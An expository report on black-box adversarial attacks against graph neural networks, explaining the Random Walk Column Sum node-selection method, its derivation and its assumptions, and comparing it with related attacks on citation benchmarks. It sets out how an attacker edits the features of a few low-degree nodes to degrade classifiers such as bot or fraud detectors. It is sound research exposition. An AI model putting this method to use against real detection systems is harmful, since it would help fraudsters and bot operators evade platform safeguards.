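# Black-box attacks on graph neural networks that change the features of a few nodes

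## What is a graph neural network, and what does attacking one mean?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of objects (nodes) joined by links (edges). It computes an output for each node from the properties of that node and of nodes within a few steps of it. Engineers use GNNs to recommend products, detect fraud, forecast traffic and predict how molecules behave. Bahi (2026) surveys twelve such fields in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* and treats GNNs as the default choice for graph data.

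An adversarial attack on a GNN is a deliberate change to the graph, usually a small one, that makes the model's outputs wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) presented what it describes as the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. Many later attacks relied on the model's parameters, its training labels or its outputs on trial inputs. *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Ma, Ding and Mei, 2020) gave the attacker almost none of this information. The attacker sees the graph but not the model's parameters or predictions, edits the features of about 1% of the nodes, and may not edit the best-connected ones. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) kept this setting and gave the choice of nodes a firmer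 mathematical basis.

### Accounts in a social network

Suppose a social platform wants to tell genuine accounts from bots. Each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that are friends. Every account has a feature vector, a list of numbers such as its age in days, its posts per day and the share of its posts that contain a link. The account's class, "genuine" or "bot", is its label. Moderators have checked a few thousand accounts by hand, and the platform knows the labels of only those accounts.

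Node classification is the task of assigning a class to every node of a graph. It is usually semi-supervised, meaning that training uses the labels of only a few nodes but the features and links of all of them. The graph has N nodes, D features per node and K classes. The matrix X holds the features, one row per node, and y_i is the true class of node i.

A conventional classifier would use only each account's own features. An account's friends are also informative, because linked accounts tend to be alike. In the 2018 paper *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, a two-layer network without access to the links reached 55.9% accuracy, while a two-layer GNN reached 79.8%. But because a GNN relies on these links, an attacker can change an account's predicted class by changing a friend's profile, without touching the account itself.

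### How features travel along edges

A GNN consists of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every node i by the same formula:

H_i = σ( Σ_j α_ij W H_j )

The H_j on the right is node j's vector from the layer below. For the first layer, it is the feature vector X_j. W is a matrix of learned weights that turns this vector into a new one, possibly of a different length. Each layer has its own W, which all nodes share. α_ij sets how much node j contributes to node i. The sum runs over the neighbourhood of i, written N_i, which by convention includes i itself, so an account's own features are included in the sum. σ is an activation function that acts on each entry separately, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Researchers call the whole operation message passing or neighbourhood aggregation.

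A small example shows the effect of stacking layers. Ana is friends with Ben, and Ben is friends with Cleo, but Ana and Cleo have no link. Each account has one feature, which is 6 for Cleo and 0 for the other two. Let W be 1 and let each layer take the average over a node and its friends. The first layer gives Ana 0, Ben 2 and Cleo 3. The second layer gives Ana the average of 0 and 2, which is 1. Cleo's feature has reached Ana in two layers, at one sixth of its size. If someone raises Cleo's feature from 6 to 12, Ana's output doubles to 2.

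In general, L layers carry a node's features at most L steps, as Kipf and Welling (2016) point out for their own model in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. How many nodes lie within L steps depends heavily on where the node is in the graph. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a social network from Google+ in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*. A few steps from an account in the densely linked core cover almost the whole graph, while a few steps from an account on the sparse outskirts cover a very small part of it. After about five steps, the spread from the outskirts reaches the core and suddenly accelerates.

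### Logits and margins

The last layer has no activation function. It gives each node K numbers, one per class, called the node's logits. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one and can be read as probabilities. Softmax keeps the logits in the same order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

The margin of a node is the logit of its true class minus the largest logit among the other classes:

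margin of i = H_i[y_i] − max over k ≠ y_i of H_i[k]

Suppose a genuine account has the logits 2.1 for "genuine" and 1.6 for "bot". The prediction is correct, with a margin of 0.5. An attack that reduces the margin by 0.4 leaves the prediction unchanged, but a reduction of 0.6 makes it wrong. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) defines the margin in the same way on the model's output scores and treats nodes with a small or negative margin as more vulnerable. Ma and colleagues (2021) also use the logit margin as a measure of how robust a prediction is. However, a node with a small margin is still safe if the attacker changes nothing close enough in the graph to affect it.

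### GCN, GAT and JK-Net

The attack experiments use three kinds of GNN, which differ mainly in how they set the weights α_ij and how they use the layers' outputs.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling computes the weights α_ij from the graph alone. It sets α_ij to 1/√(d_i d_j), where d_i is the size of N_i. A later variant uses 1/d_i, which gives a plain average. Training therefore changes W but not α_ij.

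*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the GAT, which learns how to weight each node's neighbours. It computes a score for each pair of neighbours from both nodes' vectors, then scales the scores to sum to one over each neighbourhood. Changing a node's features therefore changes both the content it passes to its neighbours and the weight that content receives.

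The jumping knowledge network (JK-Net) of Xu and colleagues combines the outputs of all its layers at the end, for instance by placing them side by side (concatenation) or by taking the largest value of each entry (max-pooling). Plain GCNs often lose accuracy beyond two layers, but this design makes deeper models workable. In their 2020 experiments, Ma and colleagues used two layers for the GCN and seven for the JK-Nets, so an altered feature could affect nodes up to seven steps away in the JK-Nets.

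### Three citation networks

The experiments run on three collections of scientific papers, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, rather than on social networks. The three datasets have been standard tests for node classification since before the first GCN, and Ngo and colleagues still included them in their 2026 benchmark. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation (with its direction ignored), and the class is the paper's subject. The features are a bag of words, a vector with one entry for each word in a fixed vocabulary.

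| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features per node | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,278 | 1,433 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,552 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,324 | 500 | 3 |

The edge counts come from Ma and colleagues (2020). Kipf and Welling list slightly more, such as 5,429 for Cora, because copies of the data differ. These graphs are small and sparse. A node has on average about four neighbours in Cora, fewer than three in Citeseer and between four and five in Pubmed (twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes).

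Accuracy figures for the same dataset are not always comparable between studies, because the share of labelled nodes varies. Kipf and Welling trained on 20 labelled papers per class, or 140 papers in Cora. In their 2020 attack experiments, Ma and colleagues trained on 60% of the nodes, or about 1,600 papers.

### The vocabulary of attacks

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) sets out the terms that most later work uses. It also gives three reasons why experience with attacks on image classifiers does not carry over directly to graphs. Edges are either present or absent, so an attacker cannot change them by a tiny amount. It is hard to say which changes to a graph would go unnoticed. Nodes also depend on one another, so changing one can affect how the model labels others, whereas changing one photograph does not affect how a trained classifier labels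 the next.

An evasion attack changes the input after the model has been trained. The bot operator edits some profiles, and the platform runs its existing model on the edited graph. A poisoning attack changes the data before training, so the platform trains its model on corrupted data. In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues measure evasion by running the cleanly trained model on the altered graph, and poisoning by retraining the model on that graph first.

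A targeted attack aims to cause errors on particular nodes. An operator who wants one bot to pass as genuine can edit that account, which Jin and colleagues call a direct attack, or edit only other accounts around it, which they call an influencer attack. An untargeted attack aims to cause as many errors as possible, on any nodes. Some papers, including *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), call this a global attack.

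The attacker can change the features of existing nodes, change the edges between them, or add new nodes. On the platform, this means rewriting a profile, making or dropping a friendship, or opening a fake account. Jin and colleagues give two examples, both involving links: fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit, and spammers who create followers to push a false story.

Papers group these changes in different ways. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) separates feature attacks from structure attacks. *JANUS* (2025), a paper on adding nodes, mainly distinguishes changing the existing graph from injecting new nodes, and it includes feature edits under "graph structure perturbation". Readers looking for feature attacks therefore cannot rely on the label alone.

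An attacker's changes, of whatever kind, must stay within a budget. Jin and colleagues count the altered entries in the feature matrix and the adjacency matrix (the table of zeros and ones that records which nodes are linked) and require the total to stay below a limit Δ. A limit of this kind doesn't restrict which nodes the attacker may edit. Ma and colleagues added that restriction in 2020.

The last distinction concerns knowledge:

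- In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, its training data and the labels.
- In a grey-box attack the attacker lacks the parameters but has some of the rest, typically the training labels, and can train a surrogate model to stand in for the real one.
- In a black-box attack the attacker has neither parameters nor training labels, only the graph and its features and, in many versions, the model's answers to queries.

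Papers differ on whether a black-box attacker can query the model. Jin and colleagues let the attacker query it for scores or labels, and *JANUS* describes such attackers as relying mostly on query feedback. Ma and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the borders between the three categories are blurry and that the meaning of "black-box" varies a great deal from paper to paper. Their own attacker sees neither the model's predictions nor its embeddings (the internal vectors it computes for nodes). Research on images sometimes calls this a "no-box" attack. This report calls it the no-query black-box setting, and the attacks discussed here are untargeted evasion attacks that change only features.

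### The transition matrix

Without the model, such an attacker still has the graph, and the graph alone is enough to compute how a random walk would move across it. Imagine a walker who stands on a node and at each step either moves to one of its neighbours or stays put, all with equal probability. The transition matrix M records these probabilities:

M_ij = 1/d_i if j is a neighbour of i or j = i, and M_ij = 0 otherwise.

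The walker stays put by following a self-loop, an edge from a node to itself, so d_i counts the node as well as its neighbours. Each row of M sums to one because the walker must end up at some node, but the columns need not sum to one.

For the three friends, Ana's row is (1/2, 1/2, 0), Ben's is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and Cleo's is (0, 1/2, 1/2). The entries of M², which is M multiplied by itself, are the probabilities of getting from one node to another in exactly two steps. In general, the entry of M^L in row i and column j is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at j after L steps.

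The only two-step route from Ana to Cleo goes through Ben, and its probability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. This is also the fraction of Cleo's feature that reached Ana through two layers of averaging. The match is exact in this toy case because a GCN that averages uses the entries of M as its weights α_ij. For a trained GCN with weight matrices and activation functions, Xu and colleagues proved a version that holds on average, under a simplifying assumption about the activations.

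## What may the attacker know and change?

From the transition matrix an attacker can work out how far a changed feature would spread, but not which nodes are open to change. Ma and colleagues set out those limits in 2020 as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks an attack set S and adds the same vector ε to the features of every node in it:

maximise L(H, y) over all sets S of nodes

subject to |S| ≤ r, and d_i ≤ m for every node i in S

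where H = f(X′), with X′_j = X_j + ε if j is in S, and X′_j = X_j otherwise.

Here f is the trained GNN, H contains its logits and y contains the true classes. The node budget r is the maximum number of nodes allowed in the attack set. The degree cap m is the maximum degree allowed for any of those nodes, where the degree d_i again counts the node itself along with its neighbours. The uniform perturbation ε has one entry per feature.

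In the example of the three friends, Ben has degree 3, while Ana and Cleo have degree 2. With r = 1 and m = 2, the attacker may not edit Ben and must edit either Ana or Cleo.

The loss L measures how wrong the model is, and it adds up one term for each node j:

L_j = max over k of H_j[k] − H_j[y_j]

The term is zero while the model classifies the node correctly, because the true class then has the largest logit. When another class has the largest logit, the term equals the gap between that logit and the true class's. Suppose a genuine account has logits of 2.1 for "genuine" and 1.6 for "bot", and an attack changes them to 1.7 and 1.9. The account's term rises from 0 to 0.2. In 2021, Ma and colleagues counted misclassified nodes instead, so the same account would add 1.

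The attacker cannot compute either objective, since both require the model f and the true classes y. A no-query attacker therefore needs a substitute that depends only on the graph.

### Choosing nodes, then changing features

The attacker first chooses a set of nodes S (node selection), then adds ε to their features (feature perturbation). Both papers by Ma and colleagues treat ε as given and study node selection.

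One reason is that a good ε depends on the subject matter. Someone attacking a bot detector may know that posting fewer links makes an account look genuine, but that doesn't help against a model that classifies scientific papers. How a changed feature spreads depends instead on the graph, which the attacker sees, and on the general design of GNNs, which is public. The same selection rule can therefore work on many graphs. A fixed ε also makes experiments easier to interpret, because if two selection rules use the same ε against the same model, any difference in accuracy comes from the choice of nodes.

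Choosing the nodes is also hard. Cora has about 4 × 10^64 sets of 27 nodes, far too many to try, and the attacker could not check the result of a trial.

*GAIM* (2024) recombines the two steps, choosing nodes and changing their features with the single aim of maximising what it calls "adversarial influence". It still limits the attacker to a small number of low-degree nodes.

### What the attacker has and lacks

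The attacker sees every node and edge in the graph. The attacker also has general knowledge of the features, such as which ones matter for the task and whether raising or lowering them pushes a prediction towards a given class. The attacker may know roughly what type of model the platform uses, but does not need to know the exact number of layers. Ma and colleagues planned attacks with four-step random walks and ran them against models with two and seven layers.

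The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, predictions or embeddings, or the training labels. The attacker submits one altered graph and cannot test changes on the model beforehand.

Ma and colleagues justify these limits with the example of a social network:

- The node budget reflects an attacker who controls only a few bot accounts.
- The degree cap reflects the difficulty of hacking a celebrity's account. A high degree serves as a stand-in for celebrity.
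- The lack of parameters and predictions reflects a platform that keeps its model to itself.

In the 2021 paper, Ma and colleagues explained the uniform perturbation using the example of a recommender system on social media. An attacker hacks a few well-chosen accounts and alters their demographic features so that the system shows certain political content to more of the other users. An attacker who knew each account well could tailor the change to it, but Ma and colleagues assumed the worst case for the attacker, in which no such knowledge is available.

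The formula lets the attacker pick any r nodes under the degree cap, whereas a bot operator controls only a particular set of accounts.

### The budgets in numbers

In the 2020 experiments, r is 1% of the nodes. The vector ε is nonzero for 2% of the features, rounded down. Multiplying the two gives the number of entries in the feature matrix X that the attacker changes:

| Dataset | Nodes edited | Features changed per node | Entries changed | Entries in X |
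|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27 | 28 | 756 | 3.9 million |
| Citeseer | 33 | 74 | 2,442 | 12.3 million |
| Pubmed | 197 | 10 | 1,970 | 9.9 million |

The attacker changes about one entry in 5,000 in each dataset. The 2% figure comes from the experiments, while the formal problem only describes ε as small.

These limits differ from a single limit Δ on the total number of altered entries. With Δ = 756 on Cora, an attacker could change one word in each of 756 papers, or 756 words in the most cited paper. Under the limits of Ma and colleagues, the attacker must make the 756 changes to the same 28 words in each of 27 papers, none of which has a degree above the cap.

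In their experiments, Ma and colleagues set the "10%" cap by taking the 10% of nodes with the highest degree and setting m to the lowest degree among them. The "30%" cap is set the same way and gives a lower m, which limits the attacker to less connected nodes.

These percentages are approximate because several nodes can have the same degree. Suppose ten accounts have the degrees 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 15. The top 30% are the accounts with degrees 6, 6 and 15, so m is 6. Read literally, the condition d_i ≤ m admits both accounts of degree 6 and excludes only the account of degree 15. Many nodes in a sparse citation network share a degree, so the caps may exclude somewhat fewer nodes than the percentages in their names.

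### Attacker nodes in Nettack

The idea that an attacker controls only some of the nodes predates the 2020 paper and appears in Nettack, a 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues that aims to change the prediction for one target node. They distinguish the target from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can manipulate. Any changed feature must belong to an attacker node, and any changed edge must have at least one end at an attacker node. In their experiments with influencer attacks, where the target is not an attacker node, they picked five random neighbours of the target as attacker nodes.

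In Nettack, the attacker is given the attacker nodes and chooses what to change at them, whereas in the 2020 setting the attacker is given the change and chooses which nodes receive it.

Nettack also has limits that the 2020 setting lacks. Zügner and colleagues wanted the altered graph to look normal, so they accept a change to the edges only if the degree distribution stays almost the same. They also restrict which words an attacker may add to a paper, using a network in which an edge joins any two words that occur together in some paper. A walker starts at a random word of the attacked paper and takes one step, and the attacker may add a new word only if the walker would reach it with a high enough probability. The experiments set this threshold at half the highest achievable value. This rules out words that have never appeared alongside any of the paper's existing words. Ma and colleagues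 have no such test and rely on ε being small.

Nettack's attacker knows much more. By default, the attacker knows the full graph and all features, and uses the training labels to train a surrogate model, a GCN without activation functions. The attacker plans the changes on the surrogate and then uses them against the real model.

### Attacks on embeddings

According to Ma and colleagues, only two earlier untargeted black-box attacks did not use the model's predictions, and both needed the nodes' embeddings. The papers that introduced those attacks describe the requirements differently.

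One of the two, *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2018), attacks methods such as DeepWalk, which learns an embedding for each node from random walks, without labels. The attacker adds or removes edges before DeepWalk learns the embeddings, so this is a poisoning attack. Bojchevski and Günnemann assume that the attacker knows everything about the data and the model, because they want to measure the worst case. But their method does not need the learned embeddings. It uses an earlier result that DeepWalk in effect finds a simpler approximation of a matrix that anyone can compute from the graph. The error of the best approximation can be calculated from the matrix, and the attacker looks for the edge changes that increase this error most.

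The other is GF-Attack, from *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2019). It uses only the graph filter, the part of a GNN layer that mixes features along the edges, and not the learned weights. The filter depends only on the graph and the type of model. Chang and colleagues split the filter into components and keep the T largest, on the grounds that a model's embeddings tend to lie mostly in a few components. The attacker then changes edges to push as much of the filtered features as possible outside those T components. Computing this requires the graph and the feature matrix, but no embeddings, predictions or labels.

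Chang and colleagues also describe an attacker who has the training input and "limited knowledge of the model". A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021), repeats that the attack needs no labels or predictions and adds that it assumes nothing about the number of layers.

If these descriptions are right, both attacks damage embeddings without needing to read them. GF-Attack's attacker would then know about as little of the model as the attacker in Ma and colleagues' paper. The limits on the nodes an attacker may change, and the finding that an attack on features alone can work under those limits, would be what was new in 2020, more than the attacker's lack of information.

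### Attacks that read the model's outputs

Other attackers described as "black-box" do receive answers from the model. In *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, Lan and Yuan (2026) train a program by trial and error to add one fake node for each target. The program proposes features for the new node and links it to the target. It then queries the model and receives a reward equal to the rise in the model's loss on that target. On Pubmed, the attack causes misclassification in close to 94% of cases. This figure cannot be compared with Ma and colleagues' results, because here every target receives its own fake neighbour.

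A few queries would also help an attacker who edits existing nodes. Ma and colleagues point out that so few are probably not enough to train an attack by reinforcement learning. The attacker could still use the answers to estimate how hard it is to make the model misclassify a typical node, and so choose a better attack set.

The attack in *PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) adds new nodes to the graph and needs only one query. The attacker reads the model's output for every node, either as logits or as embeddings, collects the outputs in a matrix Z, and computes the main eigenvector of Z multiplied by its own transpose. This eigenvector has one entry per existing node, which sets the weights of the edges from that node to the new ones. For a simplified GNN without activation functions, Kohli and Sikdar prove that a white-box version of this construction changes the outputs as much as the budget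 permits. The one-query version uses Z in place of the quantities in that proof that the attacker can't see, which makes the attack somewhat weaker. By default the new nodes have only zeros as features, so the damage comes from the edges.

### An attacker with labels but little of the graph

The attacker in *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does not know the model's architecture and makes no queries while planning the attack. The attack applies to heterogeneous graphs, which contain several types of nodes, such as papers and authors, and several types of edges. For each target, the attacker sees only the edges directly attached to it. The attacker also sees the features of the target, its neighbours and a limited set of candidates for new links.

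The attacker knows the true label of every target. The attacker trains a surrogate model on these labels and the visible edges, then uses it to choose which edges to swap. Each swap removes one of the target's edges and adds another of the same type, so the target's degree stays the same.

Gao and colleagues' attacker knows the labels but not most of the graph, while Ma and colleagues' attacker knows the whole graph but not the labels, so neither is strictly weaker than the other. Hiding users' friend lists would hinder Ma and colleagues' attacker more, since that attacker needs the whole graph to choose nodes.

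The table compares the attacks by what the attacker can see and change.

| Attack | Graph | Labels | Model outputs | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, Zügner and colleagues | All edges and features | Training labels | None | Features and edges at given attacker nodes |
| Bojchevski and Günnemann | All edges | None | None in the formula, though the attacker knows the model | Edges, before training |
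| GF-Attack, Chang and colleagues | All edges and features | None | None by its own account; embeddings according to Ma and colleagues | Edges |
| Ma and colleagues, 2020 | All edges, general knowledge of features | None | None | Features of at most r nodes under the degree cap |
| Lan and Yuan | Surroundings of the target | None | Prediction scores, many times | One new node per target |
| PEANUT, Kohli and Sikdar | Existing nodes to link to | None | Logits or embeddings, once | New nodes and their edges |
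| Blackknife, Gao and colleagues | Edges of the targets, features of nearby and candidate nodes | True labels of the targets | None | Edges of the targets, in swaps |

Even the narrower labels mean different things in different papers. Chang and colleagues use "restricted black-box" for an attacker who sees no outputs, but Kohli and Sikdar use it for one who reads embeddings. Kohli and Sikdar also call their attack on node classification "strictly black-box", although it reads the logits. Gao and colleagues use "strict black-box" for an attack that makes no queries.

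### The term "no-box"

For image classifiers, *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) defines a no-box attacker as one who has no information about the model and cannot access its training set or query it. The attacker trains separate image models, uses them to craft altered images and submits these to the real system. This reduced the average accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service to 15.40%.

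Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use the word more strictly in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*. Their attacker also has no substitute model and no dataset to train one on. They report an average success rate of 98.13% against ten well-known image classifiers.

The attacker in Ma and colleagues' work has more data than a no-box attacker. Semi-supervised training uses the whole graph, so an attacker who sees the graph also sees the training nodes' links and lacks only their labels. The 2021 experiments depart even further from Zhang and colleagues' strict definition, because Ma and colleagues trained 20 substitute GCNs to construct ε.

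## How can the graph alone show which nodes matter most?

An attacker with full knowledge of the model could use gradients to find the best nodes to edit. For each node i, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the node's features, X_i. Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as one feature rises. The attacker multiplies each entry by the matching entry of ε, the change to the features, and adds the products to estimate how much editing node i would raise the loss. The attacker then edits the nodes with the largest estimates.

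A no-query attacker cannot compute this gradient, so several other black-box attacks train something to replace it. Kohli and Sikdar mention two attacks that add nodes: TDGIA, which trains surrogate models, and G-NIA, which trains a generator. The attack in *GAIM* also uses a surrogate, and scores each node by how many nearby nodes it could push into the same new class. In 2020, Ma and colleagues instead showed that, under certain assumptions, the part of the gradient that depends on the model is on average the same for every node. An attacker who only wants to rank the nodes can then ignore that part.

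### How a feature travels through the layers

The argument starts from a theorem that Xu and colleagues proved for GCNs that take a plain average, with weights 1/d_i. The theorem concerns the Jacobian ∂H_j/∂X_i, a K × D matrix whose entries are the rates at which each logit of node j changes with each feature of node i.

In a network with L layers, a feature of node i reaches node j along paths of exactly L steps, which may include self-loops. The Jacobian is a sum with one term for each path. Each term multiplies the averaging weights along the path by the weight matrices W_1 to W_L and by the effect of the activations.

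The activations are the difficult part. A ReLU either passes a signal unchanged or blocks it, and which of the two happens depends on the features and on the learned weights. Xu and colleagues assume that every path through the network's units is active with the same probability ρ. On average, the activations then multiply every term by ρ, and the sum becomes:

expected ∂H_j/∂X_i = ρ · (W_L ⋯ W_1) · [M^L]_ji

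The last factor is the probability that a walker who starts at j is at i after L steps. It comes from adding up the products of averaging weights over all paths. The walk starts at the node whose output changes and ends at the node whose features the attacker edits, which is opposite to the direction the features travel. For Ana and Cleo, the factor is 1/6, as in the earlier example. The other two factors, ρ and the product of the weight matrices, are the same for every pair of nodes.

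In a 2021 paper, Ma and colleagues restated the assumption more precisely by replacing each ReLU with a random gate that passes the signal with probability γ, regardless of the signal's value, so that ρ = γ^L. The average logits are then a linear function of the features.

### The expected rise in the loss

Ma and colleagues next connect the logits to the loss L_j from the formal problem, which is the gap between node j's largest logit and the logit of its true class. This is a form of the Carlini–Wagner loss, which researchers have used to analyse attacks on image classifiers. Ma and colleagues treat it as a close approximation of cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier.

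A first-order expansion treats the loss as a straight line near the current features. The rise in the loss from adding ε to node i is then approximately:

Σ_j a_j · (∂H_j/∂X_i) ε

The vector a_j has one entry per class and shows how L_j changes with each logit of node j. If the model classifies node j correctly, L_j is zero and stays zero under a small change, so every entry of a_j is zero. If the model misclassifies the node, a_j has −1 at the true class, +1 at the predicted class and zeros elsewhere. For example, if the model misclassifies a genuine account as a bot, raising the "bot" logit by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1, and raising the "genuine" logit by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1.

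The attacker does not know a_j for any node, so Ma and colleagues make an assumption about the labels. Every node belongs to class k with the same probability q_k, and the model assigns a node of class l to class k with the same probability p(k | l), wherever the node is in the graph. The average of a_j is then the same vector c for every node, with the entries:

c_k = Σ_{l ≠ k} q_l p(k | l) − q_k (1 − p(k | k))

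The first term is the share of all nodes that the model wrongly assigns to class k. The second is the share of all nodes that belong to class k but that the model assigns to another class. Their difference, c_k, is therefore the share of nodes the model assigns to class k minus the share that belong to it.

Substituting c and the result of Xu and colleagues into the sum gives Proposition 1 of the 2020 paper. The expected first-order rise in the loss from attacking node i is:

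δ_i = C · Σ_j [M^L]_ji, where C = ρ · c · (W_L ⋯ W_1) ε

C is a single number that contains everything the attacker cannot see. It is the same for every node, so the ratio δ_i/δ_j for nodes i and j depends only on the graph.

### Random Walk Column Sum

Ma and colleagues turn the proposition into a score, the Random Walk Column Sum (RWCS):

RWCS(i) = Σ_j [M^L]_ji

Node i's score is the sum of column i of M^L. This is the expected number of walkers that end at node i if one walker starts at every node and each takes L steps. There are N walkers, so the scores add up to N and average 1.

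In the first-order expansion, the effects of editing several nodes add up. The best attack set is therefore the r nodes with the highest scores among those that the degree cap m allows. The cap only filters the candidates. One reviewer of Ma and colleagues' 2020 NeurIPS paper pointed out that m does not seem to appear in the analysis.

A graph of nine nodes shows how the score works. Nodes a and b each have edges to leaves 1 to 4, and node c has edges to leaves 5 and 6. With self-loops, a and b have degree 5, c and leaves 1 to 4 have degree 3, and leaves 5 and 6 have degree 2.

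For L = 1, the score of a node is the sum of 1/d_j over its neighbours j and itself:

- a and b each score 1/5 + 4 × 1/3 = 1.53.
- c scores 1/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 1.33.
- Leaves 5 and 6 each score 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.83.
- Leaves 1 to 4 each score 1/3 + 2 × 1/5 = 0.73.

The nine scores add up to 9. A node scores highly if it has many neighbours and those neighbours have few other neighbours, because its features then make up a large part of each neighbour's average. Leaves 5 and 6 therefore outrank leaves 1 to 4, even though they have fewer neighbours. Leaf 5 makes up a third of the average at c, while leaf 1 makes up only a fifth of the averages at a and b.

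With r = 2 and m = 5, the attacker edits a and b. With m = 3, the attacker cannot edit either of them and instead edits c and either leaf 5 or leaf 6.

### Comparison with PageRank

RWCS closely resembles PageRank, a score best known for ranking web pages. In PageRank, the walker sometimes abandons the walk and restarts at a random node. The version that Ma and colleagues use as a baseline in 2021 repeats the following update until the scores settle:

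PR(i) = (1 − α)/N + α Σ_{j in N_i} PR(j)/d_j, with α = 0.85

PageRank's random walker follows an edge with probability 0.85 at each step and restarts with probability 0.15. Expanding the PageRank update step by step shows that PageRank multiplied by N is a weighted average of the RWCS scores for all walk lengths, where length L has weight 0.15 × 0.85^L. The average walk length under these weights is 5.7 steps.

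The table gives both scores for the nine-node graph. The column for a very long walk contains the values that RWCS approaches as L grows.

| Node | Degree | RWCS, L = 1 | RWCS, L = 4 | RWCS, very long walk | PageRank × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 5 | 1.53 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.32 |
| c | 3 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Leaves 5 and 6 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Leaves 1 to 4 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

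All four versions of the score rank the nodes in the same order. The experiments on real graphs are consistent with this. When Ma and colleagues attacked a GCN on Citeseer in 2020, choosing nodes by RWCS or by PageRank raised the loss by similar amounts, and by much more than choosing them by degree or by betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. Another NeurIPS reviewer found RWCS so close to PageRank that Ma and colleagues might need to explain better what was new. The ranking was hardly new, but Proposition 1 gives a reason why a PageRank-like score should be related to a GNN's loss.

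The two scores differ more clearly when the walk is very long. *Revisiting Random Walks for Learning on Graphs* (2024) relies on a standard result about random walks on connected graphs. The share of time the walker spends at each node settles to a fixed value, wherever the walk began, unless the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes split into two groups with edges only between the groups. The self-loops in M rule out such a split. If the walker chooses among edges with equal probability, the fixed value is proportional to the node's degree. RWCS with a very large L therefore ranks the nodes of a connected graph by degree alone, and under a degree cap it would pick nodes at the cap. PageRank avoids this because the restarts keep many of the walks short.

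How soon this happens depends on the graph. Xu and colleagues note that walks converge slowly in the sparse outskirts, while in a densely linked core the number of steps needed grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes.

### The assumption about activations

In a trained network, whether a ReLU is active depends on the input rather than on chance. A hidden unit that responds to the vocabulary of one subject will be active for papers on that subject and inactive for most others. A third NeurIPS reviewer warned Ma and colleagues that the equal-activation assumption may limit how well the theory applies to real cases.

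The direct evidence for the assumption is mostly visual. For individual nodes in trained GCNs, Xu and colleagues drew a heat map of how strongly every other node affected the chosen node. They compared it with a map of where a random walk from the same node would probably end, and judged the two to be close. For a GCN with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, the heat map approximately matched a "lazy" random walk, which is more likely to stay at its current node. These comparisons cover individual nodes and do not measure the error over a whole graph.

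*On the Initialization of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tests a related assumption on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed by measuring the correlation between whether a path is active and the signal it carries. The assumption requires a correlation of 0, and the measured values are between 0.04 and 0.06 for one to three layers. However, the paper is about a network's weights before training, and training may strengthen the correlation.

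Later theoretical work also uses the assumption. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (2023) combines it with the argument of Xu and colleagues to bound how strongly one node can affect another, and the bounds hold only in expectation. Repeated use shows that the assumption is convenient but does not add evidence that it is true.

An attacker who only needs to rank the nodes can make a weaker assumption. The probability ρ may vary from path to path, as long as the paths out of one node are not consistently more active than those out of another. A node with unusual features could violate even this condition.

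The proof also multiplies the average of a_j by the average of the Jacobian, which equals the average of their product only if the two are uncorrelated. Neither of the stated assumptions guarantees this. The two could be correlated because whether the model misclassifies a node depends on the same activations that determine the Jacobian.

### Identical labels and the sign of C

The label assumption applies to each node separately, so it allows neighbours to share a class, but it rules out a model that makes more errors in some parts of the graph than in others. It also describes an average over many possible labellings, whereas the attacker faces one graph. Suppose ε makes accounts look more like bots. It then tends to raise the loss around a group of genuine accounts and lower it around a group of real bots. RWCS gives the same score to a node in either group if the surrounding edges form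 the same pattern.

The ranking also requires C to be positive. If C is negative, editing the nodes with the highest scores lowers the loss most. If C is zero, the scores don't predict how editing a node affects the loss.

The formula for c shows when this can happen. Suppose a platform has 600 genuine accounts and 400 bots, and its model mislabels 60 genuine accounts as bots and 20 bots as genuine. The model labels 440 accounts as bots, 40 more than there really are, so c is +0.04 for "bot" and −0.04 for "genuine". C is therefore positive if ε pushes the logits towards "bot", the class the model already predicts too often, and negative if ε pushes them towards "genuine".

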